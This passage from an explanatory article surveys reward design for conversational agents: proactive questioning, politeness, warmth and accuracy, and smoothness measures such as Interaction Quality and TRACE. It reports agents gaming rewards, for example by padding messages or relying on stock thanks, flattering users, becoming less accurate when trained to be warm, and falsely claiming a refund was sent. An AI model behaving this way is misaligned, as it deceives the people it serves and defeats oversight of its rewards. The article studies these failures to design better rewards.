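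| All three | 56.26 | 75.55 | 89.26 | 26.63 | 47.69 | 76.85 |

The proactivity score is the share of conversations that never demand more than low effort from the user. Giving a wrong solution to a vague request without asking anything counts as high-effort, since the user has to find and correct the mistake. An agent therefore can't get a good score just by never asking questions. The personalization score covers only conversations in which the agent asks something.

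On the software task, the full reward lowered success by only half a point compared with success-only training, and raised proactivity by 33 points and personalization by 32. The two interaction rewards also conflict to some extent. Proactivity was 87.15 without the personalization reward and 75.55 with all three rewards.

Results on the research task are less uniform. Training with the full reward gave slightly higher success than training on success alone (26.63 against 25.45), and personalization rose by almost 29 points, but proactivity rose by only 8. Removing the proactivity reward lowered proactivity by less than 3 points, compared with almost 38 on the software task. The test has only 100 questions, so small differences are weak evidence. Clipping may also contribute to this unevenness. A research answer is either right or wrong, so the low-effort bonus can't raise the reward for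 a right answer unless the agent has lost points on the user's preference.

In these figures, success-only training clearly made personalization worse, lowering it by 12 points on the software task and 17 on the research task. One preference that the agent had never seen in training was for questions in a computer format called JSON. Compliance with it fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when Sun and colleagues left out the personalization reward. Proactivity barely changed, falling by about 1 point on the software task and rising by 2 on the research task, so by this measure the agent didn't become much more of a burden on users.

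GPT-5-Nano both trained the agent and judged its questions, which might have inflated the results. When four other OpenAI models simulated the user in the software task, proactivity ranged from 74.85 to 89.45 and success from 54.66 to 58.06, so the agent had not simply adapted to one simulator. The test does not show whether any simulated user judges effort as a person would.

### Learning to ask better questions

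During training on the software task, the number of questions per conversation rose from about 0.5 to 1.2, and most of the added questions were low-effort. Medium-effort questions became more common and then less common, while high-effort questions stayed rare. The agent seems to have learned to ask more questions before it learned which ones to ask. When trained without the proactivity reward, it kept asking more medium- and high-effort questions.

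A preliminary test of the reward values shows how much the penalties discouraged:

| Reward for questions | Questions | Good questions | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51.39% |
| Penalties | 0.81 | 0.72 | 89.57% |
| Penalties and bonuses | 1.10 | 1.02 | 92.72% |

The penalties removed most of the bad questions, but they also removed 70% of the good ones. Adding the bonuses brought a few good questions back. The share of questions that were good was much higher after training, but this measure does not show how many good questions were lost.

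The trained agent learned when to ask questions. On vague software requests, the share of conversations with at least one question rose from 50% to 100%, while it stayed low on precise requests. The habit carried over to the harder task of repairing the code, where success on vague requests rose from 29% to about 36%. On precise requests, where there was little to ask about, success fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%.

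### PPP with real programmers

Sun and colleagues then recruited 33 people with programming experience to work through 100 repair tasks with each of three agents: the PPP agent, the same model before training, and GPT-5. The PPP agent received an overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5. It solved 71% of the problems, while the untrained model solved 70% and GPT-5 solved 85%. People rated the PPP agent nearly as highly as GPT-5 even though it fixed fewer problems, which suggests that its conduct in the conversation affected their ratings.

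The agent asked at least one question in 98% of conversations, compared with 35% for the other agents. Participants thought the number of questions was about right in 79% of cases. It asked more low-effort and more high-effort questions than the other agents, although high-effort questions had been rare in simulation. Some participants complained that it asked too many questions or very general ones, and that it repeated itself when they couldn't supply a detail.

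The study leaves out the most useful comparison, an agent trained on success alone. Without it, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the interaction rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general. The participants could also see the full description of the problem and the correct fix. A real user with a vague complaint would have neither, and would probably find the same questions harder to answer.

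### Penalties, limits and better habits

A simpler alternative to judging each question is to penalize every request to the user. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, tested three sizes of penalty. The penalties reduced the demands on users but could also reduce success, because the agent explored too little. Their method, BAO, first trains the agent on examples of careful planning and use of earlier information. During reinforcement learning, it penalizes a request to the user only if the previous action was also a request, so that the agent has to gather some information between requests. It also penalizes failed attempts that end too early.

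In one of the puzzle tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.69 with BAO and 0.53 with UserRL, an earlier method. BAO also lowered the share of the model's actions that involved the user from 38% to 21%. Without BAO's penalties, the score was slightly higher (0.72), but the share was again 38%. In these tasks, the model asks the user to check a proposed answer, so the results don't show how BAO would affect clarifying questions. Yao, Cen and colleagues present BAO as an alternative to hand-made rewards like PPP's, but their main experiments don't compare the two.

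Developers can also limit questions without training the agent. In customer service tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that limits of one, two and three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 73%, 52% and 36%. The agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score, much of which they earned without asking anything, but only 49%, 71% and 80% of the improvement that came from asking questions. On research tasks, limits of one to eight questions reduced the demand on attention by only 16% and lowered the score by 3.1 points. Telling customer service agents to ask sparingly, without setting a limit, reduced the demand on attention by 16%.

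Because a limit doesn't help the agent choose which questions to keep, Zhang and colleagues had the model review each question before sending it, using a record of everything the user had already said. This reduced the cost by a further 13% and removed 20% of the least valuable questions but only 5% of the most valuable. Without the record, the review removed good and bad questions alike.

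## Politeness

A penalty for each turn gives the same score to the curt late-delivery conversation, A, and the courteous one, B. A politeness score separates them easily, but it creates a different problem. If the judge's politeness ratings were the whole reward, GRPO would score the four conversations like this:

| Conversation | Politeness | GRPO score |
|---|---|---|
| A (curt, refund issued) | 0.2 | −1.72 |
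| B (courteous and quick, refund issued) | 0.9 | +0.47 |
| C (courteous but repetitive, refund issued) | 0.9 | +0.47 |
| D (warm, no refund) | 1.0 | +0.78 |

D gets the highest score although the customer never received her money. Developers can reduce this problem by rewarding the refund as well. But the ratings are also questionable, because making a false promise or asking for the same order number a third time isn't considerate.

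### The theory of face

Most work on politeness in language goes back to the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who set out their theory in *Politeness* (1987). They start from "face", the image of themselves that people want others to respect. Positive face is the wish to be approved of, and negative face is the wish not to be imposed on. Many ordinary acts threaten one or the other. Asking a customer for her order number imposes on her a little, while telling her she ordered the wrong dish implies disapproval. People use politeness to soften these threats.

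Speakers can soften what they say with positive or negative politeness. *Polite Task-oriented Dialog Agents* (Silva, Semedo and Magalhães, 2022) summarizes positive politeness as expressing solidarity, optimism and gratitude, and negative politeness as showing restraint and avoiding directness. An agent using positive politeness might say "You've been so patient, let's get this sorted", while one using negative politeness might ask "Could I trouble you for the order number?"

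Brown and Levinson also proposed a rough formula for how serious a threat is, and therefore how much politeness it calls for:

W = D + P + R

Here W is the weight of the threat, D is the social distance between the speaker and the listener, P is the power the listener has over the speaker, and R is how great an imposition their culture considers the act. Nobody can measure these exactly, but the formula explains why no single amount of politeness is always right. A support agent is usually a stranger to the customer, and the customer has some power over the company because she can complain or go elsewhere. Distance and power hardly change within one conversation, so the size of the request matters most. "Could you send me the order number?" is polite enough. If the agent needs a photograph of her passport, it should give a reason and perhaps apologize. The same apology before a request for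 the order number would sound strange, or even sarcastic.

The theory also allows for bluntness in urgent situations, such as warning someone who is about to be hit by a bus.

Culture affects how people judge politeness, so a politeness score is hard to reuse in another country. *Can You be More Social?* (Wang, Papangelis and colleagues, 2020) studied messages to drivers in the United States and had native English speakers judge them, partly to limit such differences. An agent trained on those judgments might well seem too familiar or too distant to customers elsewhere.

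### Friendliness, empathy, flattery and agreement

An agent can be polite without being friendly or empathetic, and without flattering the person or agreeing with them. Friendliness expresses closeness, and empathy shows an understanding of someone's feelings. Flattery is praise that the person hasn't earned, and agreement means accepting what the person says.

Suppose the customer with the late dinner claims the company owes her three free meals. The agent could answer, "I understand why you'd expect more after such a long wait. I can refund the whole order, but I can't add free meals." This is polite and shows some empathy without agreeing with her. "Ugh, worst night ever, right?" is friendly, but many people would find it too familiar from a company they are complaining to. "You're so right, and what wonderful taste in restaurants!" flatters her and agrees with her, which leaves her expecting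 three meals she won't get.

Politeness, flattery and agreement are easy to confuse because each can appeal to the wish for approval. A score based on pleasant wording may therefore reward all three. The confusion matters in practice. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered and agreed with users too readily.

Wang and colleagues found that politeness and cheerfulness can have different effects. They studied 4 million pairs of text messages between a ride-sharing company's human support staff and new drivers, who had to complete steps such as a background check before their first trip. One program scored how polite each staff message was, and another scored how positive its words were. Drivers were about 3.8 percentage points more likely to reply within a day when a message was one standard deviation more polite, but 4.7 points less likely when it was one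 standard deviation more positive.

The researchers suspected that the second result came from congratulations such as "your background check is complete!", which need no answer, but removing these messages made no difference. When they kept only messages with a question mark, the effects shrank to +1.6 points for politeness and −0.4 for positivity. Politeness and positivity were also associated with a higher chance of completing a first trip within a week, but only by about 0.1 points, which a company would hardly notice. These are correlations, so staff may have written more politely to drivers who were already keen.

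### Phrase lists, classifiers and judges

The simplest way to score politeness is to look for polite phrases. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* used a list of eight: "thanks", "please", "I'm sorry", "no worries", "have a great day" and three ways of softening a request ("may I", "if I may" and "if you don't mind"). The researchers used it to measure trained chatbots, not to reward them, and it would make a poor reward. Here is how many of the eight phrases appear in four invented messages:

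| Situation | Message | Phrases found |
|---|---|---|
| A polite refusal | "I can see why you'd want that fee back. It's too late for a refund, but I can remove next month's." | 0 |
| A needed interruption | "Stop there. The person asking for that code isn't from your bank." | 0 |
| A repeated apology | "I'm sorry! Could you please send the order number again? Thanks, and I'm sorry to keep asking." | 3 |
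| A courteous falsehood | "Thanks for waiting. I've sent your refund. Have a great day!" (The agent has sent nothing.) | 2 |

Scoring the four messages with the list ranks them in almost exactly the wrong order. The first two treat the customer well but score zero, while the other two score higher despite wasting her time or deceiving her.

A classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, can take account of the whole sentence, so the word "please" does not guarantee a high politeness score. The classifier that Wang and colleagues used gave 0.27 out of 1 to "Please download the Partner app to confirm your account", which is really an order. It gave 0.97 to a longer message that introduced the writer, shared good news and asked "Could you please text me a clear photo".

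Most of these classifiers learn from the Stanford Politeness Corpus, a collection of requests from Wikipedia and the question-and-answer websites of Stack Exchange. Five people rated each request. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, used 5,480 of the requests, half labelled polite and half rude. Their classifier, trained on the Wikipedia requests, correctly labelled 85.0% of new Wikipedia requests but only 70.2% of those from Stack Exchange, where guessing would give 50%. A conversation about a refund probably differs more from the Wikipedia requests than the Stack Exchange requests do, since both sites contain written requests between internet users.

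When Niu and Bansal applied the classifier to lines from films, it was usually right but made some odd mistakes. "They were in a car accident" scored 0.10, presumably because an accident is unpleasant. "Excuse me, does that flask belong to this man?" scored 0.03.

The classifier would probably do only slightly better than the phrase list on the four messages. It has learned to score negative words and direct openings as rude, which would count against the refusal and the interruption. It also scores one message at a time, so it would score a fourth apology the same as the first. It can't detect whether "I've sent your refund" is true, because the wording is the same either way.

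A model judge with written criteria can avoid some of these mistakes. The criteria might include "If the agent refuses, does it give a reason and offer what it can?" or "Does the agent apologize again without fixing the problem?" A judge that sees the whole conversation can count the apologies, and it can make an exception for urgent warnings if the developer anticipated them. The falsehood is harder to catch, because the judge needs the record of tool calls as well as the conversation. Gao and colleagues' judge, whose criteria include empathy, gave full marks for communication to an agent that promised a report it never sent. A judge may also give higher scores for more and more courtesy, and an agent trained on those scores can learn to supply it.

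Some developers instead use a reward model trained on people's general preferences, which may score a refusal low however well the agent words it. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained small reward models 25 times on different parts of two collections of human preferences, to compare how the models scored examples they had and hadn't been trained on. The models readily learned that people like replies that do what the user asked. But when people had preferred a refusal, the models tended to get the preference right only if they had been trained on that example.

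### A politeness classifier as the reward

Niu and Bansal were among the first to train a conversational model with a politeness reward. They began with a model that had learned to continue dialogue from 245,000 short film conversations. During reinforcement learning, it wrote a reply, and the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply was polite became the reward, R. Training then lowered the following total:

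L = L_imitation + βL_politeness

L_politeness = −(R − 0.5) × log p(reply)

The first part is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the film's real next line, which keeps the replies sensible. In the second part, p(reply) is the probability the model gives to its own reply. If the classifier scores a reply at 0.9, R − 0.5 is +0.4 and training makes that reply more likely. If it scores the reply at 0.2, the difference is −0.3 and training makes the reply less likely. Niu and Bansal set β, the weight on politeness, to 2.

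They compared this with several other approaches. One trained the model with a politeness label in front of each conversation, so that a user could later set the level. Another mixed the model's word choices with those of a second model trained only on polite lines. The simplest picked a reply from ten stock phrases, such as "thanks.", "no problem." and "can you clarify?". Two people rated each system's replies to 300 conversations from 1 to 5, both for politeness and for how well the reply fitted the conversation:

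| System | Politeness (people) | Quality (people) | Politeness (classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.11 | 3.42 | 0.49 |
| Politeness reward | 3.50 | 3.54 | 0.61 |
| Politeness label | 3.63 | 3.39 | 0.72 |
| Mixed with a polite model | 3.23 | 3.05 | 0.61 |
| Ten stock phrases | 3.66 | 2.99 | 0.93 |

The reward made the model clearly more polite without making its replies worse. The small rise in quality could be due to chance. However, both people and the classifier rated the stock phrases as the most polite, even though their quality was the lowest. A model trained only to maximize this reward could therefore just say "thanks" instead of learning to converse.

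Niu and Bansal also tried replacing the fixed baseline of 0.5 with one that gave a reply a positive reward only if it was more polite than the model's usual reply. The replies got worse, and Niu and Bansal suspected that constantly raising the standard pushes a model towards a few generic, very polite answers.

The model with the politeness reward and the mixed model both averaged 0.61 on the classifier, but people rated the first 3.50 and the second only 3.23. The reward also encouraged some flattery. When one film character said "pretty song", the trained model answered "you sound like a goddess".

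Film dialogue has no task to complete, so a reply can lose some content without doing much harm. A shopping agent has to keep the product details right. Silva and colleagues used the same kind of reward to train an agent that recommends clothes, and increased the weight on politeness to see what would happen. They measured how much the wording of the agent's replies overlapped with the original replies in the data, using a score from 0 to 100 called BLEU:

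| Weight on politeness (β) | Overlap with the original reply | Politeness (classifier, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 66.3 | 64.5 |
| 5 | 33.6 | 75.2 |
| 10 | 29.4 | 78.8 |

Raising the weight from its lowest value to 5 halved the BLEU overlap. Some change is necessary, since a more polite reply needs different words, and BLEU doesn't show whether the missing words were a greeting or a necessary detail such as a shoe size. But the human ratings suggest that the agent's changes did more harm than good even at the lowest weight. On a scale from 1 (rude) to 3 (polite), people rated its replies 2.17 on average, compared with 2.45 for the originals. They considered only 58% of its replies grammatical, compared with 79% of the originals.

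Silva and colleagues had more success when they left the agent unchanged and used a second model to rewrite its replies. The version that best preserved content scored 87.8 for overlap and 80.7 for politeness, although they tested it on a broader set of replies. People found the rewritten replies about as polite as the originals, which were already neutral or polite and so left little to improve.

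### Politeness that nobody rewarded

An agent can also become more polite because people respond well to politeness. In *Way Off-Policy*, the chatbots that became more polite and cheerful had learned from 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 earlier chatbots, with rewards for reactions such as laughter and positive sentiment. The researchers suggest that polite messages had drawn more of these reactions. The bot rewarded only for laughter became the most supportive and cheerful, and the one rewarded only for getting people to write more became very polite.

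This happened only when training included a penalty for drifting away from the original language model. Without the penalty, the bots collected rewards more easily by asking a question every turn and filling each message to the 30-token limit. One of them asked, "where did you say to me?" The evidence for politeness is only suggestive, because the researchers wrote their list of eight phrases after noticing the change it was supposed to measure.

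In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) trained new chatbots on about 45,000 exchanges and had 80 people talk to them. The best trained bots drew more laughter and positive sentiment than the original language model, but people rated their conversations lower. The original model scored 16.0 in total across five qualities, each rated out of 7, while the two main trained versions scored 12.2 and 11.3. The trained versions scored lower even for empathy, at 2.3 and 2.4 against 3.1, although that difference is small for 40 ratings per bot. The largest gap was in diversity, because the trained bots repeated themselves with phrases such as "I hope you have a great day".

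A further comparison of eight bots used one reward at a time. The bot rewarded for its own positive wording received the lowest total rating (12.1), and the one rewarded for not repeating itself received the highest (15.5). The ratings are uncertain by about 2 points either way, but they do not suggest that cheerful wording alone makes a conversation better.

### Matching the user instead of maximizing

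A reward that always rises with politeness conflicts with the theory of face, under which the right amount of politeness depends on the situation. One alternative is to make politeness adjustable. People rated Niu and Bansal's labelled model at 3.70 for politeness on its polite setting, 3.15 on neutral and 1.19 on rude. Wang and colleagues built a similar control into a model that answers drivers' questions. On politeness, most raters preferred the more polite version for 44% of 200 test messages and the ordinary version for 13%. The control didn't affect whether the answers were appropriate, but only about a third were appropriate in either version.

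An adjustable agent still needs a way to choose its setting. In *A framework to co-optimize task and social dialogue policies using Reinforcement Learning*, Pecune et al. (2020) addressed this by studying rapport, the feeling of connection between two people. Rapport is closer to friendliness than to politeness, but it raises the same question of how much is enough. They generated conversations between an agent and simulated users. Some users had the goal of building rapport and others only of completing the task, and the agent's behaviour varied in the same way. Crowd workers supplied the sentences, and each conversation received a single rapport rating.

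Rapport was higher when both sides tried to build it or when neither did. Small talk apparently doesn't help with a user who only wants to complete a task, and a businesslike agent can disappoint a user who wants to chat. Pecune et al. based a social reward on this pattern and trained two agents, and the one that took the user's goals into account performed better.

In the late delivery example, a reward of this kind might give the agent credit for a short apology to a customer who writes only "Order 4471, late, refund please", and for a warmer one to a customer who describes her ruined anniversary. But the agent would have to infer what the customer wants from a few words, and a wrong guess could be worse than moderate politeness for everybody. The ratings also came from scripted conversations with simulated users, so they don't show what real customers would prefer.

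### The cost of warmth in accuracy

Courtesy can make replies dull, repetitive or incomplete. A more serious problem is that a warmer model may become less truthful. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, using five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o. They took 3,667 real messages to language models, had each reply rewritten to sound warmer while keeping its content, and trained the models to imitate the new replies. They used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, so the models had no reward to exploit.

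Ibrahim and colleagues compared the original and warm models on four sets of factual questions with known answers. The warm models' error rates were higher by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. These increases are large, since the original error rates were between 4% and 35%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages.

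What the user wrote alongside the question also made a difference:

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

A warm model was most likely to be wrong when the user was upset or mistaken, as many people who contact customer service are.

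Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop by the smallest model, so the training had not damaged their general abilities. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but this accounted for little of the difference. The researchers then trained two of the models on the same conversations with replies rewritten to be direct and emotionally neutral. These cold models ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

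The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that *Nature* published the study in April 2026. The study has a more cautious title, in which warmth "can reduce accuracy". The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives an example of what can go wrong. Asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models say that this is a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response" and discuss how fascinating it is.

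The study's measure of warmth compares how likely a text is to follow "The friend said" with how likely it is to follow "The stranger said", so it measures closeness, which belongs with positive politeness. The study doesn't test whether training a model to say things like "I'm afraid that isn't correct", which is polite even to a stranger, would cause errors. Its results therefore don't show that politeness in general makes models less accurate.

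The models also had no task to complete, and their training did not penalize wrong answers. A task-success reward would discourage falsehoods that make the agent fail its task, but it might miss others. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, for example, dropped τ-bench's check on what the agent tells the customer. An agent trained with their reward could issue the correct refund, assure an upset customer that it would arrive within the hour when it takes five days, and still earn a reward of 1.

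## Smoothness

In late-delivery conversation C, the agent was courteous but kept asking for an order number it already had. A politeness score can't separate C from B, which was courteous and quick. A penalty per turn ranks C lower, but only because it is longer. Neither score reflects the repeated requests.

Smoothness covers failures like this one. It is easier to measure in parts:

| Problem | Example | A sign that a program could look for |
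|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | The customer wants a refund and the agent offers a new order | A reply far in meaning from the request, or low confidence from the speech recognizer |
| Repeated question | "Could I take that order number once more?" | Two nearly identical messages from the agent |
| Correction by the user | "No, a refund." | A message that rejects the last reply or restates an earlier request |
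| Lost context | The agent asks which restaurant it was after the customer has named it | A question about a detail already in the conversation |
| Long pause | The caller waits and then says "Hello?" | A gap longer than some limit |
| Interruption | The agent starts talking while the caller is reading out a number | Overlapping voices |

A short conversation can still be jarring. Suppose the customer writes, "Refund for order 4471, please, it came an hour late." The agent asks what she would like to order. She repeats that she wants a refund, the agent confirms one for order 4417, and she has to correct the number. This takes only three turns, one fewer than B, and the agent could apologize politely throughout. By contrast, planning a complicated trip might take twelve turns without a misunderstanding.

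### How Interaction Quality works

Interaction Quality is a score from 1 to 5 for how well a telephone conversation with a computer is going. Alexander Schmitt, Stefan Ultes and others developed it at Ulm University in Germany. *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction* (Schmitt, Schatz and Minker, 2011) described an early version that could estimate the quality at any point in a call.

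The scores come from experts who listen to recorded calls, because callers' ratings of their own calls vary a great deal. For the main collection, LEGO, three experts rated 200 calls to Let's Go, a bus information line. The calls contained 4,885 exchanges, each made up of one system utterance and the caller's answer. At each exchange, every expert rated the call up to that point from 5 (satisfied) down to 1 (extremely unsatisfied), and the median of the three ratings became the score. In a separate study with 38 users, expert scores correlated with the users' own ratings at 0.66, so they are an imperfect substitute for those ratings.

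A program then computes 16 features of the call at each exchange. Some concern only the latest exchange, such as whether speech recognition succeeded, its confidence score, and whether the system repeated its previous question. Others cover the last three exchanges or the whole call, such as the number of recent repeated questions and the share of answers successfully recognized. None of the features concerns buses or whether the caller found the right one.

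Finally, an estimator learns to predict the experts' score from these features. Early estimators used a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting examples into classes. Researchers test an estimator by averaging the share of 1s it labels correctly, the share of 2s, and so on up to 5. Guessing would give 0.20. The support vector machine scored 0.55, compared with 0.69 for a human rater, and was within one point of the right score 89% of the time.

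These figures were too high. The usual test put different parts of the same call in the training and test data, so an estimator could be trained on the first ten exchanges of a call and then tested on the first eleven. Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, kept each call entirely in either the training or the test data, and the support vector machine's score fell to 0.44, with 86% of estimates within one point. He replaced it with a neural network that processes the exchanges in order and learns which earlier ones matter, which scored 0.54, with 94% within one point.

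### Training on Interaction Quality alone

In 2017, Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, in *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*, used the estimated score as the reward for training a dialogue system:

R = −T + 5(IQ − 1)

T is the number of turns and IQ is the estimated score at the end. The formula closely follows the older reward, which gave 20 points for success and −1 per turn. A final score of 5 adds the same 20 points, a score of 1 adds nothing, and each step up the scale adds 5 points, which offsets the penalty for five turns.

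Two of their example dialogues, both successful, show how much the rewards can differ. In a dialogue from the system trained on success, the user asks for European food "in the expensive price range". The system repeats its greeting and then asks about the price range three times before it recommends a café. The estimator gave this dialogue a 1. In a dialogue from the system trained on Interaction Quality, the system checks that the user wants international food, asks about price and area, and recommends a restaurant. The estimator gave this one a 4. If each system utterance counts as a turn, the first dialogue took seven turns and the second took six. The success rewards are then close, at 13 for the first and 14 for the second, while the Interaction Quality reward is −7 for the first and 9 for the second.

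The estimator had learned only from bus calls, but because its features don't depend on the subject, Ultes and colleagues could use it unchanged for other tasks. They trained systems in simulation to find restaurants and hotels in Cambridge and San Francisco, and laptops. Their results also include a sixth domain, televisions. For each domain, they tested three rates of simulated misunderstanding and trained on 1,000 dialogues, then tested on 100, repeating everything three times. These are averages over the six domains:

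| Simulated error rate | Success: trained on success → on IQ | Estimated IQ: trained on success → on IQ | Turns: trained on success → on IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2% → 92.5% | 3.11 → 3.42 | 5.8 → 5.6 |
| 15% | 73.0% → 70.7% | 2.71 → 3.28 | 7.2 → 6.2 |
| 30% | 59.5% → 55.2% | 2.47 → 2.87 | 8.2 → 7.5 |

With no simulated errors, training on Interaction Quality barely reduced task success, but the reduction grew as misunderstandings became more common. Of the 18 combinations of domain and error rate, four had a statistically significant drop in success and none had a significant rise. The largest of these drops, from 79% to 66%, was for Cambridge hotels at the 15% error rate. Ultes and colleagues suggest that when the recognizer makes many mistakes, even a successful dialogue is unpleasant, so the Interaction Quality score no longer separates success from failure very well. They propose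 rewarding success and satisfaction together.

The gain in Interaction Quality is less impressive than it looks, because the same estimator provided the reward and measured the result. A system could learn to score well on the estimator without satisfying users. Ultes and colleagues therefore also trained systems for finding restaurants in Cambridge on telephone calls with real people, recruited through the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk. After each call, the user said whether they had found all the information they wanted and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 6. One reward used success, another used estimated Interaction Quality, and a third replaced that estimate with the user's own rating. The researchers trained two systems with each reward.

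All three rewards led to similar success rates. Users were slightly more satisfied with the systems trained on estimated Interaction Quality than with those trained on task success, and slightly more satisfied again with those trained on users' own ratings. This is better evidence than the simulations, but it comes from only two systems per reward and from the easiest domain. Asking users directly worked at least as well as the estimator, but the estimator doesn't need callers to answer a questionnaire.

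In *On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning*, Ultes, Miehle and Minker tested the reward on the bus task itself. The system earned 20 points only if its final score was at least 4. It succeeded in 56.3% of simulated calls, compared with 45.4% for a system trained on task success, but the difference was not statistically significant. The average final score rose only from 1.5 to 2.0, so most calls were still bad by this measure.

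Ultes's later neural network estimator slightly improved the reward. At the highest error rate, success averaged 83% for systems trained on success, 81% with the older estimator and 82% with the new one. The new estimator also led to shorter dialogues, with 7.7 turns instead of 8.2. Success still fell in some cases, such as from 90% to 84% for San Francisco restaurants at the middle error rate. Ultes tested this version only in simulation.

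### Signals from the shape of a conversation

Interaction Quality depends heavily on the speech recognizer, which a text-based agent doesn't have. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, November 2025) proposes a method called TRACE, whose signals can be computed from any transcript with timings. TRACE turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Messages with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together, and a conversation forms a path from one embedding to the next.

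TRACE measures the shape of this path. These are some of its signals:

| Signal | How TRACE calculates it | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest self-similarity | The highest similarity between any two of the agent's replies | The agent is stuck |
| Volatility | The average distance between consecutive turns | The conversation jumps about |
| Trend in relevance | Whether the distance from the user's message to the agent's reply grows or shrinks | The agent is losing or finding the thread |
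| Drift from the goal | The distance from the conversation's average embedding to the user's stated goal | The conversation has wandered off |
| Median gap | The middle value of the time between turns | The exchange is sluggish or rushed |

A statistical model called a random forest then predicts the user's satisfaction from these signals. It never receives the words, although a program needs them to calculate the embeddings.

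Gooding and Grefenstette used about 2,100 conversations between paid participants and an AI assistant, each with a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. They tested whether a model with no training data from the user in question could pick the higher-rated conversation in each of 5,423 pairs with different ratings. TRACE was right 68.20% of the time. A model judge that read the full transcript was right 70.04% of the time, which is not significantly different. Combining the two raised accuracy to 80.17%.

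The large gain suggests that the two methods make different mistakes, and they disagreed on 38.7% of the pairs. TRACE did better on brainstorming (74.4% against 67.5%), while the judge did better on accessibility support (75.1% against 70.6%). However, the judge may have been a fairly weak baseline. It scored each transcript once, using a whole number from 1 to 5, so it could easily give both conversations in a pair the same score. Some of the gain may come from breaking those ties.

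The individual signals help separate smoothness from efficiency. An extra turn was associated with a drop of about 0.08 points in satisfaction, and a rise of 0.1 in the greatest self-similarity with a drop of about 0.5. By this rough comparison, a moderate increase in the agent's repetitiveness was associated with the same drop in satisfaction as six or seven extra turns. The timing of a breakdown also mattered, with satisfaction lowest when a good first reply was followed by an erratic conversation and highest when the agent recovered from a poor start and stayed steady.

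Other signals would be risky to reward without more study. Gooding and Grefenstette write that satisfaction rises with cohesion, the similarity between the user's messages and the conversation so far, but their results table shows the opposite sign. Cohesion also lowered satisfaction when the agent's replies were becoming less relevant, perhaps because the user was repeating a request. In brainstorming, a longer, less direct path did no harm.

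Gooding and Grefenstette also only predicted which conversation people preferred, and did not train an agent. The link between repetition and dissatisfaction comes from agents that were not trained to lower their self-similarity. An agent trained on TRACE might keep asking for the order number in different words, which would lower its self-similarity without helping the customer.

### Timing in voice agents

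A one-second pause hardly matters in a text chat, but on the telephone it can make the caller wonder whether anyone is there. Many newer voice models are full-duplex, meaning they listen while they speak and have to decide continuously whether to talk. The agent should stop if the caller says "wait" but carry on if the caller says "uh-huh", which linguists call a backchannel.

Pauses are just as ambiguous. In a transcript from *Instruct-FD* (2026), Moshi, an open voice model, is instructed to wait until the user finishes. The user says "So I've got something on my mind today" and pauses. Moshi says "What's that" 0.16 seconds later, just as the user begins to explain.

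*Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ORISE, a method Chen and colleagues used in 2025 to teach a small voice model to stop for interruptions and continue through backchannels. ORISE used reinforcement learning with one reward for a whole conversation. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* that such a reward makes it hard to tell which decisions were good or bad.

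Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRin*, tested a simple timing reward on Moshi. They used 43 hours of natural conversation, cut into about 1,300 two-minute clips, and multiplied two scores:

R = R_interruption × R_response

R_interruption is the share of the agent's utterances that overlap the user's speech by no more than one second. R_response is the share that begin within one second of the end of the user's last utterance. The reward is the product of the two, so an agent that responds promptly but constantly interrupts earns little. For example, if the agent speaks four times, overlaps the user by more than one second once and responds late twice, the reward is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

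Hsiao and colleagues first trained Moshi with ordinary GRPO. Their own method, ASPIRin, treats all words as one action, "speak", and all silence as another, so the update concerns only when the agent talks and not which words it uses. They compared only two attempts at a time, so the better one got +1 and the worse one −1, however small the difference between them. A separate test gave these results:

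| | Moshi | Ordinary GRPO | ASPIRin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over during a user's pause | 49.5% | 70.4% | 48.6% |
| Takes over when a backchannel would do | 43.6% | 70.9% | 36.4% |
| Takes its turn when the user has finished | 74.8% | 85.7% | 76.5% |
| Responds to an interruption | 90.1% | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| Delay after an interruption | 1.16 s | 0.61 s | 0.99 s |
| Quality of that response (GPT-4o, out of 5) | 3.89 | 3.25 | 3.73 |

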